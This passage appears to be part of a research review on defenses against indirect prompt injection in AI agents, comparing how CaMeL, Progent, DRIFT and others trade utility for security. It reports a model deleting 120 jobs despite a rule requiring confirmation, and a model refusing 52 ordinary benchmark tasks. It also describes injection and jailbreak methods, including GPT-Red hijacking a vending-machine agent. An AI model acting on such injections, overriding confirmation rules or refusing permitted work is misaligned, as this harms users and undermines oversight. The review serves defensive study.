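CaMeL lowers Gemma-4-12B's benign utility by 27.8 points, but its utility under attack by only 7.9. With no defense, Gemma-4-12B was the easiest of the 15 models to attack. Attacks succeeded on 357 of 929 pairs, and its utility was 18 points lower under attack than without. CaMeL prevented all 357 successful attacks, which offset most of the utility lost by adding the defense. Since agents spend most of their time on data that nobody has tampered with, benign utility is usually the better measure of how much utility a defense sacrifices.

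Across the 15 models, those with higher benign utility without CaMeL tend to lose more points when it is added (rank correlation about 0.90). They also tend to keep a smaller share of their original utility (rank correlation about −0.53). These correlations probably exaggerate the pattern, because the undefended score is used to calculate both capability and loss. A lucky undefended run makes a model look both more capable and more damaged by the defense.

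The utility that remains under a defense matters most to someone choosing a model. Qwen3.5-9B is the best of the 15 models with no defense, but with CaMeL it completes only 32.0% of user tasks, while Gemma-4-12B completes 53.6%. An operator who plans to use CaMeL would therefore choose the wrong model by comparing undefended scores.

### Two families of models

Comparing sizes within a family removes some of the differences between developers. This table uses benign utility:

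| Model | No defense (%) | CaMeL: points lost | CaMeL: share kept (%) | Progent: points lost | Progent: share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5 | 7.2 | 59 | 4.1 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0 | 13.4 | 59 | 6.2 | 81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4 | 23.7 | 50 | 5.1 | 89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0 | 36.1 | 45 | 5.2 | 92 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1 | 19.5 | 49 | 16.5 | 57 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5 | 16.5 | 67 | 14.4 | 71 |
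| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4 | 27.8 | 66 | 9.2 | 89 |

With CaMeL, the larger Qwen3 models lose more by both measures, but the two larger Gemma 4 models keep a greater share of their performance than the smallest one. This is probably because the larger Gemma 4 models are better at writing programs. CaMeL had no runnable program in 22.9% of runs with the smallest Gemma 4 model, compared with 3.3% with the largest.

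With Progent, larger models keep a greater share of their utility in each model family. This is the study's best evidence that weaker models lose proportionally more utility to an architectural defense, but successful attacks also increase greatly with model size. The share of the 929 pairs in which an attack succeeds rises from 3.0% to 14.2% across the Qwen3 sizes and from zero to 12.7% across the Gemma 4 sizes.

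Larger models don't seem to write laxer policies, but they are easier to attack successfully, and their policies aren't enough better to make up for it. With no defense, the attack success rate rises with model size from 6.8% to 29.9% in Qwen3 and from 0.6% to 38.4% in Gemma 4. Progent reduced the number of successful attacks by 56% on Qwen3-1.7B, 68% on the 4B model, 78% on the 8B model and 53% on the 32B model, with no clear trend across sizes.

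Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's capability correlated with how often its programs, policies, graphs or plans failed. Across the 15 models, no correlation was stronger than 0.33 in either direction, and none was statistically significant. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate trend could still exist.

Part of the reason may be that benign utility measures a different skill from the one these defenses need. Granite-4.2-8B completes 75.3% of user tasks with ordinary tool calls but only 9.3% under CaMeL, where it failed to produce a runnable program in 68% of runs, usually because it returned no code. LFM2.5-2.6B completes 72.2% with no defense and at most 21.6% with any of the five defenses. Both models might have had a lot of training on standard tool calls and little on the unusual formats that the defenses use. If so, their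 developers could fix much of the problem without making the models generally more capable.

### Agents that do almost nothing

Some of the best security results in the study come from agents that complete very few tasks. With DRIFT, no attack succeeded against four of the models, but those models completed only 4.7% to 9.5% of the attacked user tasks. Two of them, LFM2.5-2.6B and Granite-4.2-8B, used about 7,100 and 5,600 tokens per run, compared with 25,500 and 33,800 with no defense, so they seem to have stopped soon after starting. Granite's zero attack success rate with CaMeL has the same explanation.

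When Gemma-4-E2B ran with Progent or IPIGuard, no attack succeeded and the model still did a reasonable amount of work. But this is a small improvement, because only six attacks had succeeded without a defense.

A defense can make a weak model less secure. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 33 times with no defense, 38 times with Progent and 71 times with IPIGuard. The increase with Progent could be chance, but the increase with IPIGuard is too large for that. IPIGuard may have helped Llama organize its tool calls and so complete attacks it would otherwise have failed to carry out. This is only a guess, because Llama's benign utility hardly changed (20.6% with no defense, 21.6% with IPIGuard).

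Some defenses seem to help weak models with their legitimate work. DRIFT raised the benign utility of Qwen3-8B from 47.4% to 53.6%, and its utility under attack from 36.1% to 51.0%. Writing a plan first might help a model that tends to lose track of its task. But Xu and colleagues let each model call in DRIFT produce up to 8,192 tokens, four times the limit for the other systems, which might account for some of the gain.

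### Why a fixed rule can cost strong models more

The CapLite results show more clearly which parts of a defense reduce utility, because Xu and colleagues removed its parts one at a time on eight of the models. The most important part is the final check, which blocks a call unless the user's request contains every value that determines whom or what the call affects. Without this check, average benign utility rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

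The same eight models averaged 47.2% with no defense, so the check accounts for only about a quarter of the lost utility. The rest is lost because CapLite requires a model to plan all its changes in advance and doesn't let it loop over records or choose between actions depending on what it finds.

The cost of the check itself varies a lot with the model:

| Model | Benign utility with the check (%) | Without the check (%) |
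|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.7 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 24.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 25.8 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.9 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 41.2 | 52.6 |

Without the check, the two strongest models gained about 11 points each and the two weakest gained nothing. A rule lowers utility only if the model would otherwise have completed the task. Qwen3-1.7B rarely gets as far as a correct payment, so a rule that blocks payments makes little difference to it. Stronger models run into the rule more often, so greater capability can't reduce this part of the utility loss.

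A user who answers the agent's requests for confirmation could reduce this loss of benign utility, but the study had no such user. CapLite asked for confirmation in 123 of its 1,046 failed benign runs. If user answers had made all 123 succeed, CapLite's average benign utility would have risen from 28.1% to about 37%, still far below the 59.4% measured without a defense.

Bad plans were a more common cause of failure. In 43% of the failed runs, the plan had missing or incorrect calls, and most of these plans contained no call that would change anything. The undefended agents also failed about 40% of their tasks, so CapLite did not necessarily cause all these failures.

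Whether CapLite or CaMeL reduces task completion less depends on the model. Under attack, Granite-4.2-8B completes 21.3 percentage points more of its tasks with CapLite than with CaMeL, which requires the model to write code. Gemma-4-12B writes reliable programs and completes 13.5 points more with CaMeL.

### The cost in tokens

CaMeL increases token use more for weak models than for strong ones, which makes their runs more expensive and slower. When a program fails, the model gets up to ten chances to repair it, and each attempt uses more tokens. In one Slack task under CaMeL, Qwen3-1.7B was called 30 times without ever running a tool.

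CaMeL's token use falls steadily as model size increases in both families, from 125,200 per run for Qwen3-1.7B to 64,600 for Qwen3-32B, and from 101,200 for Gemma-4-E2B to 36,100 for Gemma-4-12B. With CaMeL, the smallest Gemma 4 model uses almost ten times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the largest uses less than twice as many.

A small model can still take much less computation to run, because computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. By that estimate, Qwen3-32B under CaMeL needs about ten times as much computation per run as Qwen3-1.7B. But Qwen3-1.7B completes only 10.3% of user tasks, so the savings are worthwhile only if those are the tasks the user needs.

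### Hosted models

Most companies use larger models through a developer's service. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on five such models, using 57 user tasks from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites. It left out Workspace because that suite's long documents often kept the agents from completing either the user's task or the attacker's. It compared AgentDojo's fixed attack with an adaptive one, in which another model revised the injections over six rounds with only each version's success rate as feedback.

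This table shows benign utility for three of the architectural defenses:

| Model | No defense (%) | Progent (%) | DRIFT (%) | CaMeL (%) | CaMeL: share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 57.9 | 66.7 | 28.1 | 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 63.2 | 49.1 | 26.3 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 45.6 | 40.4 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5 | 78.9 | 59.6 | 38.6 | 43 |

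Four of the five models lost more points with CaMeL than with any of the other nine defenses. The exception was GPT-5.4-mini, which lost slightly more with DRIFT and with two filters that remove suspicious text. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored highest with no defense and lost the most points with CaMeL (50.9), but the share of its undefended score that each model kept had no clear relation to how strong the model was. With only five models from four developers, only a very strong trend would probably be visible.

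Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o write Progent's policies and DRIFT's plans for every model, as the designers of those defenses had done, so their results don't show what happens when a weak model writes its own. GPT-4o's policies may be why Progent lowered scores by only 3.5 to 10.6 points, compared with an average of 15.6 in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of task. DRIFT lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's benign utility from 95.2% to 38.1% in the Slack suite but raised it from 56.3% to 75.0% in Banking. The Banking suite has only 16 tasks, so the increase amounts to three tasks.

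CaMeL gave the best protection. The adaptive attack succeeded on at most 1.8% of the 389 pairs with any model, compared with at most 7.7% for Progent and 9.0% for DRIFT. However, the security gained for the lost utility depends on the model. With CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini lost 40.4 points of benign utility, and its attack success rate fell from 52.4% to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 29.8 points, and its rate fell from 1.8% to 0.5%. On these results, most operators of Haiku would probably not accept that loss of utility, though a stronger attacker might have broken the undefended model more often, which would make CaMeL more valuable.

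Ma and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on AgentDyn, the benchmark in which tool results may contain legitimate instructions. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's benign utility from 46.7% to 6.7%, compared with a drop of 3.5 points on AgentDojo. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 36.7% to 1.7%. With DRIFT, both models scored 18.3%. With ROPE, a defense that blocks a call when a sensitive value comes from untrusted content, GPT-4o-mini scored 43.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.0%.

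The researchers did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because each suite would have needed new policies, but they note that the benchmark's creators measured zero utility with CaMeL for every model they tried. The kind of task can therefore matter much more than the model. If the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document, a defense that fixes the plan before the agent reads the document will usually keep the agent from completing the task, however good the planner is.

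### Agents that run shell commands

Coding agents are hard to protect with these defenses because they often have one very general tool, the command line. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two architectural defenses to such an agent. One was a version of Progent that checks each command against a list of permitted operations. The other was a simplified CaMeL-style gate that sets its rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything. The gate omits CaMeL's interpreter and its separation between the planner and untrusted text, so the agent still reads the injection.

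They tested each defense on about 200 combinations of task and attack per model, drawn from 20 of the benchmark's 56 attacks. The utility figures are for these attacked runs, with a language model as the judge:

| Model | Utility: no defense (%) | Utility: CaMeL-style gate (%) | Utility: Progent version (%) | Attack success: no defense (%) | Attack success: CaMeL-style gate (%) | Attack success: Progent version (%) |
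|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.6 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.5 | 41.5 | 43.5 | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.5 | 64.5 | 25.5 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 |

Neither defense clearly reduced attack success on any model, yet the Progent version cut the utility of three models by 64% to 75%. The attacks probably still succeeded because many of them involve small changes to project files, such as a configuration file or a list of dependencies. A coding agent needs permission to edit such files to do its job, so a rule that allows the user's task often allows the attack too.

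Progent produced the only statistically clear change, raising the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%. This increase is hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's low rate in the main benchmark to a spending limit that cut many runs short, and such a limit may also have kept its undefended rate low in this test.

We can conclude little about the original CaMeL from these results, and Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions to their own adaptations. But the results do show that a company can't expect a defense designed for a fixed set of tools to give the same protection when attached to a command line. The loss of utility had no simple relationship to model capability. With the Progent adaptation, the weakest and strongest models each lost more than 60% of their utility, while Qwen2.5-14B lost only 10%.

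### The strongest models tested

The best evidence that architectural defenses hinder stronger models less comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tested CaMeL on systems of several cooperating agents. They used five models, including two frontier models from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although both companies have since released newer ones. In the CaMeL condition, each agent has its own copy of the defense. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' stricter version, also protects the messages between agents.

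They used two benchmarks. AssetOpsBench has tasks about industrial equipment, such as finding the sensors that could reveal an overheating compressor. After removing 29 tasks that nobody could complete because the data didn't exist, the researchers had 112. MultiAgentDojo is AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with the tools divided among several agents. These are the shares of tasks completed without attacks:

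| Model | AssetOpsBench: no defense (%) | AssetOpsBench: CaMeL (%) | AssetOpsBench: multi-CaMeL (%) | MultiAgentDojo: no defense (%) | MultiAgentDojo: CaMeL (%) | MultiAgentDojo: multi-CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
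| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |

AssetOpsBench largely avoids the floor effect, because even the weakest model completes 64.3% of tasks with no defense. With CaMeL, that model's completion rate falls by 43.8 points, while GPT-5.5's falls by 5.4, which is small enough to be due to chance.

In MultiAgentDojo, the comparison between models also depends on whether lost utility is measured in points or as a share of the original. With multi-CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.5 both lose 20.6 points, but GPT-5.5 keeps 76% of its utility, while Flash-Lite keeps 26% and can then do almost nothing. The two models in the middle lose about 50 points each, so the loss in points first rises with capability and then falls.

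Fable 5's results are harder to interpret. It refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, its utility fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL, but these tasks may be easier than the full set of 97 used for the other models. On AssetOpsBench, Fable 5 lost 21.4 points with CaMeL, four times as many as GPT-5.5, although the two performed about equally well with no defense. Being a frontier model therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss of utility.

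The overall trend is still the opposite of the one among the 15 open-weight models, where the better models lost more utility with CaMeL. The range of models may explain the difference. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each kept only about half of their MultiAgentDojo utility with CaMeL, similar to many of the open-weight models. Perhaps a model has to be considerably better than these at writing programs before it loses little utility with CaMeL. An older comparison is consistent with this. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a benign utility of 83.0% for an undefended GPT-4o on AgentDojo and cites a published figure of 53.6% with CaMeL, almost the same loss as Gemma-4-12B's.

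The other explanation is that the two studies measured performance losses with different causes. Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL with its security policies, which block some legitimate calls whichever model is planning. Like CapLite's check, these policies reduce a strong model's task completion more, because the strong model would otherwise have completed the task. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies and with fuller tool descriptions, so the remaining loss came mainly from planning without seeing the data, which better planners can partly overcome. A study could separate the two explanations by running the same models with and without the policies.

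If the second explanation is right, the frontier results understate how much CaMeL would reduce task completion in practice. A bank would want to turn the policies on to protect its payments, and GPT-5.5 would then fail some tasks however well it planned.

Strong models may also benefit less from architectural defenses. With no defense, 36.1% of the 949 attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded, and CaMeL reduced this to 0.5%. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defense, so on this benchmark CaMeL reduced its utility by 13.4 points with no measurable gain in security. However, the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks may succeed against GPT-5.5. For a model like this, the main benefit of CaMeL would be protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

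## Arguments about more capable and more autonomous agents

The measurements so far cover existing models, but an operator choosing a defense also has to guess how the problem will change. Optimists often argue that better models will make injection a minor problem. Common counterarguments are that attackers will improve too, that autonomous agents will face more attacks, and that open-ended work will make architectural defenses harder to use.

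### Will better models make injection a minor problem?

The optimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To resist an injection, a model mainly has to understand who is entitled to give it instructions.
2. More capable models understand this better.
3. Attack success rates are already falling with new releases.
4. Injection will therefore become a minor problem as models improve.

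Some evidence suggests that smarter models handle crude attacks better. OpenAI says that early models often obeyed a plain command edited into a Wikipedia article, and that models have become less vulnerable to this as they have become smarter. But attackers then turned to social engineering. In 2025, outside researchers showed OpenAI an attack on ChatGPT disguised as a routine work email. It succeeded in 50% of tests with one particular user request, which told the agent to check every source that could supply information on the subject and so gave it a reason to act on what the email said. OpenAI compares spotting such an attack to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, and even a model that understands the instruction hierarchy perfectly can lack that context.

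A model can also understand a rule, know who it came from, and still break it. The Opus 5 system card describes a session in which the model was reminded to get the user's explicit confirmation, in the current turn, before deleting any data. The model quoted the reminder in its reasoning, decided that an earlier request to clean up counted as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs. The session involved no injection, and such cases may be rare.

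The release of Claude Opus 5 gave the claim about falling rates a lot of support. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "our least prompt injectable model yet".

However, The Decoder explains that the zero attack success rate holds only with Auto Mode turned on, which scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode the rate was 3.7%, and the less capable Sonnet 5 did better. The result is therefore better evidence that layered defenses protect agents than that capability does. The sample is also fairly small. If the scenarios are a random sample of what agents encounter, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with attacks working in up to about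 2.3% of scenarios.

Earlier results for Anthropic's Chrome extension show a similar pattern. In November 2025, Anthropic tested four models against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The rates are shares of the attacks that each model encountered:

| Model | Attack success, model alone (%) | Attack success, with improved safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
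| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 1.4 |

Moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 did not change the rate, while the safeguards reduced it by 80% to 86% for every model. An optimist could reply that the safeguards include classifiers, which are models and may also improve. That is plausible, but it's a different argument from the one about agents understanding whose instructions to follow.

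Critics also object that falling attack success rates on fixed attack sets overstate security. In the AutoDojo tests, Ma and colleagues protected GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injections. None of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones did. With another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% for fixed attacks to 33.4% for adaptive ones. The attacker never learned which defense it faced. According to TechFeed, Anthropic also warns that static benchmarks can overstate robustness because real attackers keep adapting.

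This objection weakens the evidence for progress but doesn't refute it. With no defense, the same adaptive attack succeeded about half the time against GPT-4o-mini but rarely against Claude Haiku 4.5. Some newer models are clearly harder to redirect, even for an attacker who adapts. It is still uncertain whether capability is the reason, and whether a low attack success rate will be low enough.

### Attackers will have better models too

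Attackers can use language models to write and revise injections. If stronger models are better at this, and attackers get them about as soon as defenders do, then attacks and defenses could improve together, leaving the attacks' success rate roughly unchanged.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how the attacker's and target's capabilities interact. It tested jailbreaks, not injections, on more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The researchers first removed the attacking models' safety training so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using several methods, and the study measured the share of requests on which the best method succeeded at least once.

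Better attackers succeeded more often, in a nearly straight line against their scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge and reasoning. Better targets gave in less often. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, both as fractions, the gap is:

gap = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*x*) = ln( *x* / (1 − *x*) )

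The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 95% to 97% counts for more than going from 50% to 52%. The median line that Panfilov and colleagues fitted across targets is:

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

They use it to forecast how a human attacker would do, assuming a human score of 89.8%. The formula gives these predictions for three hypothetical targets:

| Target's score (%) | Gap | Predicted attack success (%) |
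|---|---|---|
| 80.0 | 0.79 | 64 |
| 89.8 | 0 | 31 |
| 95.0 | −0.77 | 11 |

So a human attacker whose ability stays the same succeeds less often as models improve. But if the attacker uses a model that also scores 95%, the gap is zero again and the prediction returns to 31%. The curve supports optimism only if the defenders' models become more capable than the attackers.

The finding about attackers probably applies to injection better than the finding about targets does. Writing persuasively and learning from failures should help with both jailbreaks and injections, and Ma and colleagues expect their injections to get stronger if a better model writes them. But capability explains little of the difference in resistance to injection among frontier models, so a more capable target isn't necessarily safer. The defender's task is also different. A jailbreak comes from the user, whom the model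 is supposed to help, so the model has to judge whether the request is harmful. It can reject an injection just because the instruction is in a tool result, at least when the user hasn't asked it to follow instructions found there.

Even for jailbreaks, training could outweigh general ability. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to how Meta trained them. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. The researchers also warn that their curve might not hold for a model trained specifically to attack, which could be far better at attacking than its general score suggests.

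OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained by reinforcement learning against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still complete their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on its own copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on either side, so the difference could be partly due to GPT-Red making more attempts. GPT-Red may also have an advantage against OpenAI's models in particular. Even so, the result casts doubt on Anthropic's statement eight months earlier that human researchers consistently outperform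 automated systems at finding creative attacks.

GPT-Red also worked outside a benchmark. In one test, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red also trains the defense, so it is hard to say whether it helps attackers or defenders more. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of the tool's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the training did not affect the model's normal capabilities and did not work by making it refuse legitimate requests. A stronger attack tool could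 make everyone safer if developers find each attack before criminals do.

Developers have advantages over attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) points out that an earlier automated attacker could read the target's full reasoning, which the company hides from outsiders. OpenAI also has far more computing power than most criminals, and it does not give the public access to GPT-Red. But ordinary attackers don't need GPT-Red. The attacker in AutoDojo used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which anyone could pay to use.

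A model that resists its developer's own attacker may not resist other people's attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the Opus 5 system card on attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan's competitions. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though GPT-Red could break GPT-5.5 and almost never broke GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 had already been trained against precursors of GPT-Red, which may have brought most of the available gain. GPT-6 Astra later did much better on a newer set of Gray Swan attacks, so the training may now protect against a wider range of attacks.

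### More autonomy means more exposure

The total harm from attacks on agents can rise even if each document an agent reads is less likely to compromise it. This would happen if, as agents become more autonomous, they read more text from strangers, have more powerful tools, and work with less human review, and these changes outweigh the fall in the attack success rate.

The expected yearly loss from injections is a product:

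expected loss = documents read × share with an injection × attack success rate × share of hijackings nobody stops × loss per hijacking

Suppose a company replaces an assistant that handles a few emails with an agent that runs most of its purchasing. All of these figures are invented:

| | Assistant | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read per day | 50 | 5,000 |
| Share with an injection | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
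| Attack success rate, per injected document | 2% | 0.2% |
| Successful hijackings per year | 0.37 | 3.65 |
| Share that nobody stops in time | 20% | 80% |
| Loss per hijacking | $200 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $15 | $5,840 |

The new model is ten times as resistant to attack, but the expected loss is 400 times as high. Keeping the loss at its old level would require an attack success rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000.

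The easiest assumption to defend is that agents read a lot of external content. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* notes that agents may process thousands of external inputs a day, so even low attack success rates mean real risk. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document and advertisement a browser agent encounters as a possible route for an attack.

Comparing yearly totals makes autonomy look worse than it is, because the totals leave out the extra work the new agent does. It reads 100 times as many documents, so the expected loss per document is only four times as high. If each document is worth about as much to the company as before, the extra work may justify the extra risk.

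More powerful tools increase the damage an agent can do. In a demonstration from OpenAI, a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. An assistant that could only draft text could not have sent it. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber and signals intelligence agency, warned that autonomy, tool access and operational privileges can together create opportunities for injection.

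But powerful tools can still have limits. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects that customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so it uses ordinary software to limit the refunds. In the purchasing example, a hard limit of $200 on payments to unfamiliar sellers would reduce the expected loss from $5,840 to $584, even if the agent were just as easy to deceive.

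The loss of human review is harder to make up for. The Arena's organizers note that records of an agent's actions are too long and complex for a person to check effectively. A user who reads only the final answers would miss any attack that leaves no sign in them.

Review can focus on risky actions, though, and the number of these need not grow as fast as the amount an agent reads. OpenAI designed a ChatGPT safeguard called Safe Url to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. If an agent reads 100 times as many pages but sends data out no more often, the user has no more requests to check. Reviewing only risky actions works less well for an agent whose job consists of them, such as one that pays hundreds of bills a day, because the user may start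 approving payments without checking them.

The argument therefore holds for companies that give agents more access without new controls, but it doesn't establish that autonomy must increase harm. It also shows that one can infer little about risk from an attack success rate without knowing how much the agent reads and what it can do.

### Open-ended work and fixed plans

Limits on tools are architectural defenses, and many of the stricter ones decide what an agent may do before it reads any untrusted text. The last argument is that this will suit future agents badly:

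1. Such defenses protect the user by fixing the plan or the permissions in advance.
2. In open-ended work, the right actions depend on what the agent reads.
3. The defense must therefore either block legitimate work or let untrusted text influence what is allowed.
4. As people give agents more open-ended work, these defenses will become less useful.

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content, then measured how often the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded against undefended models:

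| Kind of task | Example | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change an address to one given in the request | 43.3 | 36.2 |
| Parameters open | Pay the bill in a named file | 63.9 | 54.6 |
| Action open | Do everything on a to-do list at a web address | 87.5 | 83.3 |

Attacks succeeded about twice as often when the user left the action open as when the request specified everything. This makes sense because an agent that has to take its tasks from a web page can't treat every instruction on the page as an attack. The action-open group is probably small. Its published rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests as few as 24 pairs of user and injection tasks. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as which tools they use. But the groups ranked in the same order for both models, and the gaps are large.

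Consistent with these results, OpenAI advises users to give the agent specific tasks and avoid requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." This advice is sensible, but following it means giving up much of what makes an autonomous agent attractive.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which are architectural defenses, stopped most attacks on action-open tasks. Each kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task, even against adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues explain that with Progent and DRIFT, the policy or plan for many action-open tasks contains only read-only tools. The agent then can't follow an attacker's instruction to send money, but it also can't pay a bill on the user's to-do list.

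AgentDojo contains few tasks that would expose this problem. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan. Li and two of the other researchers had earlier helped design DRIFT. The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 user tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 pairs of user and injection tasks. Every user task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

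These are the shares of user tasks completed without attacks:

| Model | No defense (%) | CaMeL (%) | Progent (%) | DRIFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 0 | 25.0 | 36.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 0 | 3.3 | 11.7 |

CaMeL's scores of zero result from its fixed program. Li and colleagues found that Progent instead had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes built up over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool.

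The opposing view is that capable models will write better plans and policies. The table offers a little support. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well with no defense, but Gemini kept 48% of its utility with Progent and 71% with DRIFT, compared with 13% and 56% for GPT-4o. Tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues add support, since GPT-5.5 lost only 5.4 points with CaMeL on AssetOpsBench. All four models in the table are also old. Li and colleagues report that the defenses remained ineffective on newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those are no longer frontier models either.

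Better planning helps most when the user has chosen the action but left out the details. For example, a good planner can foresee that a shop may ask for a login code and include a step that fetches the code from the user's email. If the task is to carry out an arbitrary to-do list, the planner must either allow almost every action, which gives no protection, or stop and ask the user.

AgentDyn instructed every agent to complete its tasks without requesting confirmation. If a user were present, an agent could show them the to-do list and ask for a single approval, though this would make it somewhat less autonomous.

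A system can also consider who wrote the text. David C relays a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the agent may act on a to-do list with the user's privileges if only the user can edit it, but not if strangers can. Greater capability doesn't help much here, because the agent needs to know who can edit the list, and the text may not reveal that.

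Not all architectural defenses need a fixed plan. ROPE only checks where sensitive values came from, and in tests by Ma and colleagues it preserved most of GPT-4o-mini's utility on AgentDyn. The argument is therefore strong against designs like CaMeL and weaker against designs like ROPE, although an agent using a ROPE-like design still can't pay a stranger's new bill on its own.

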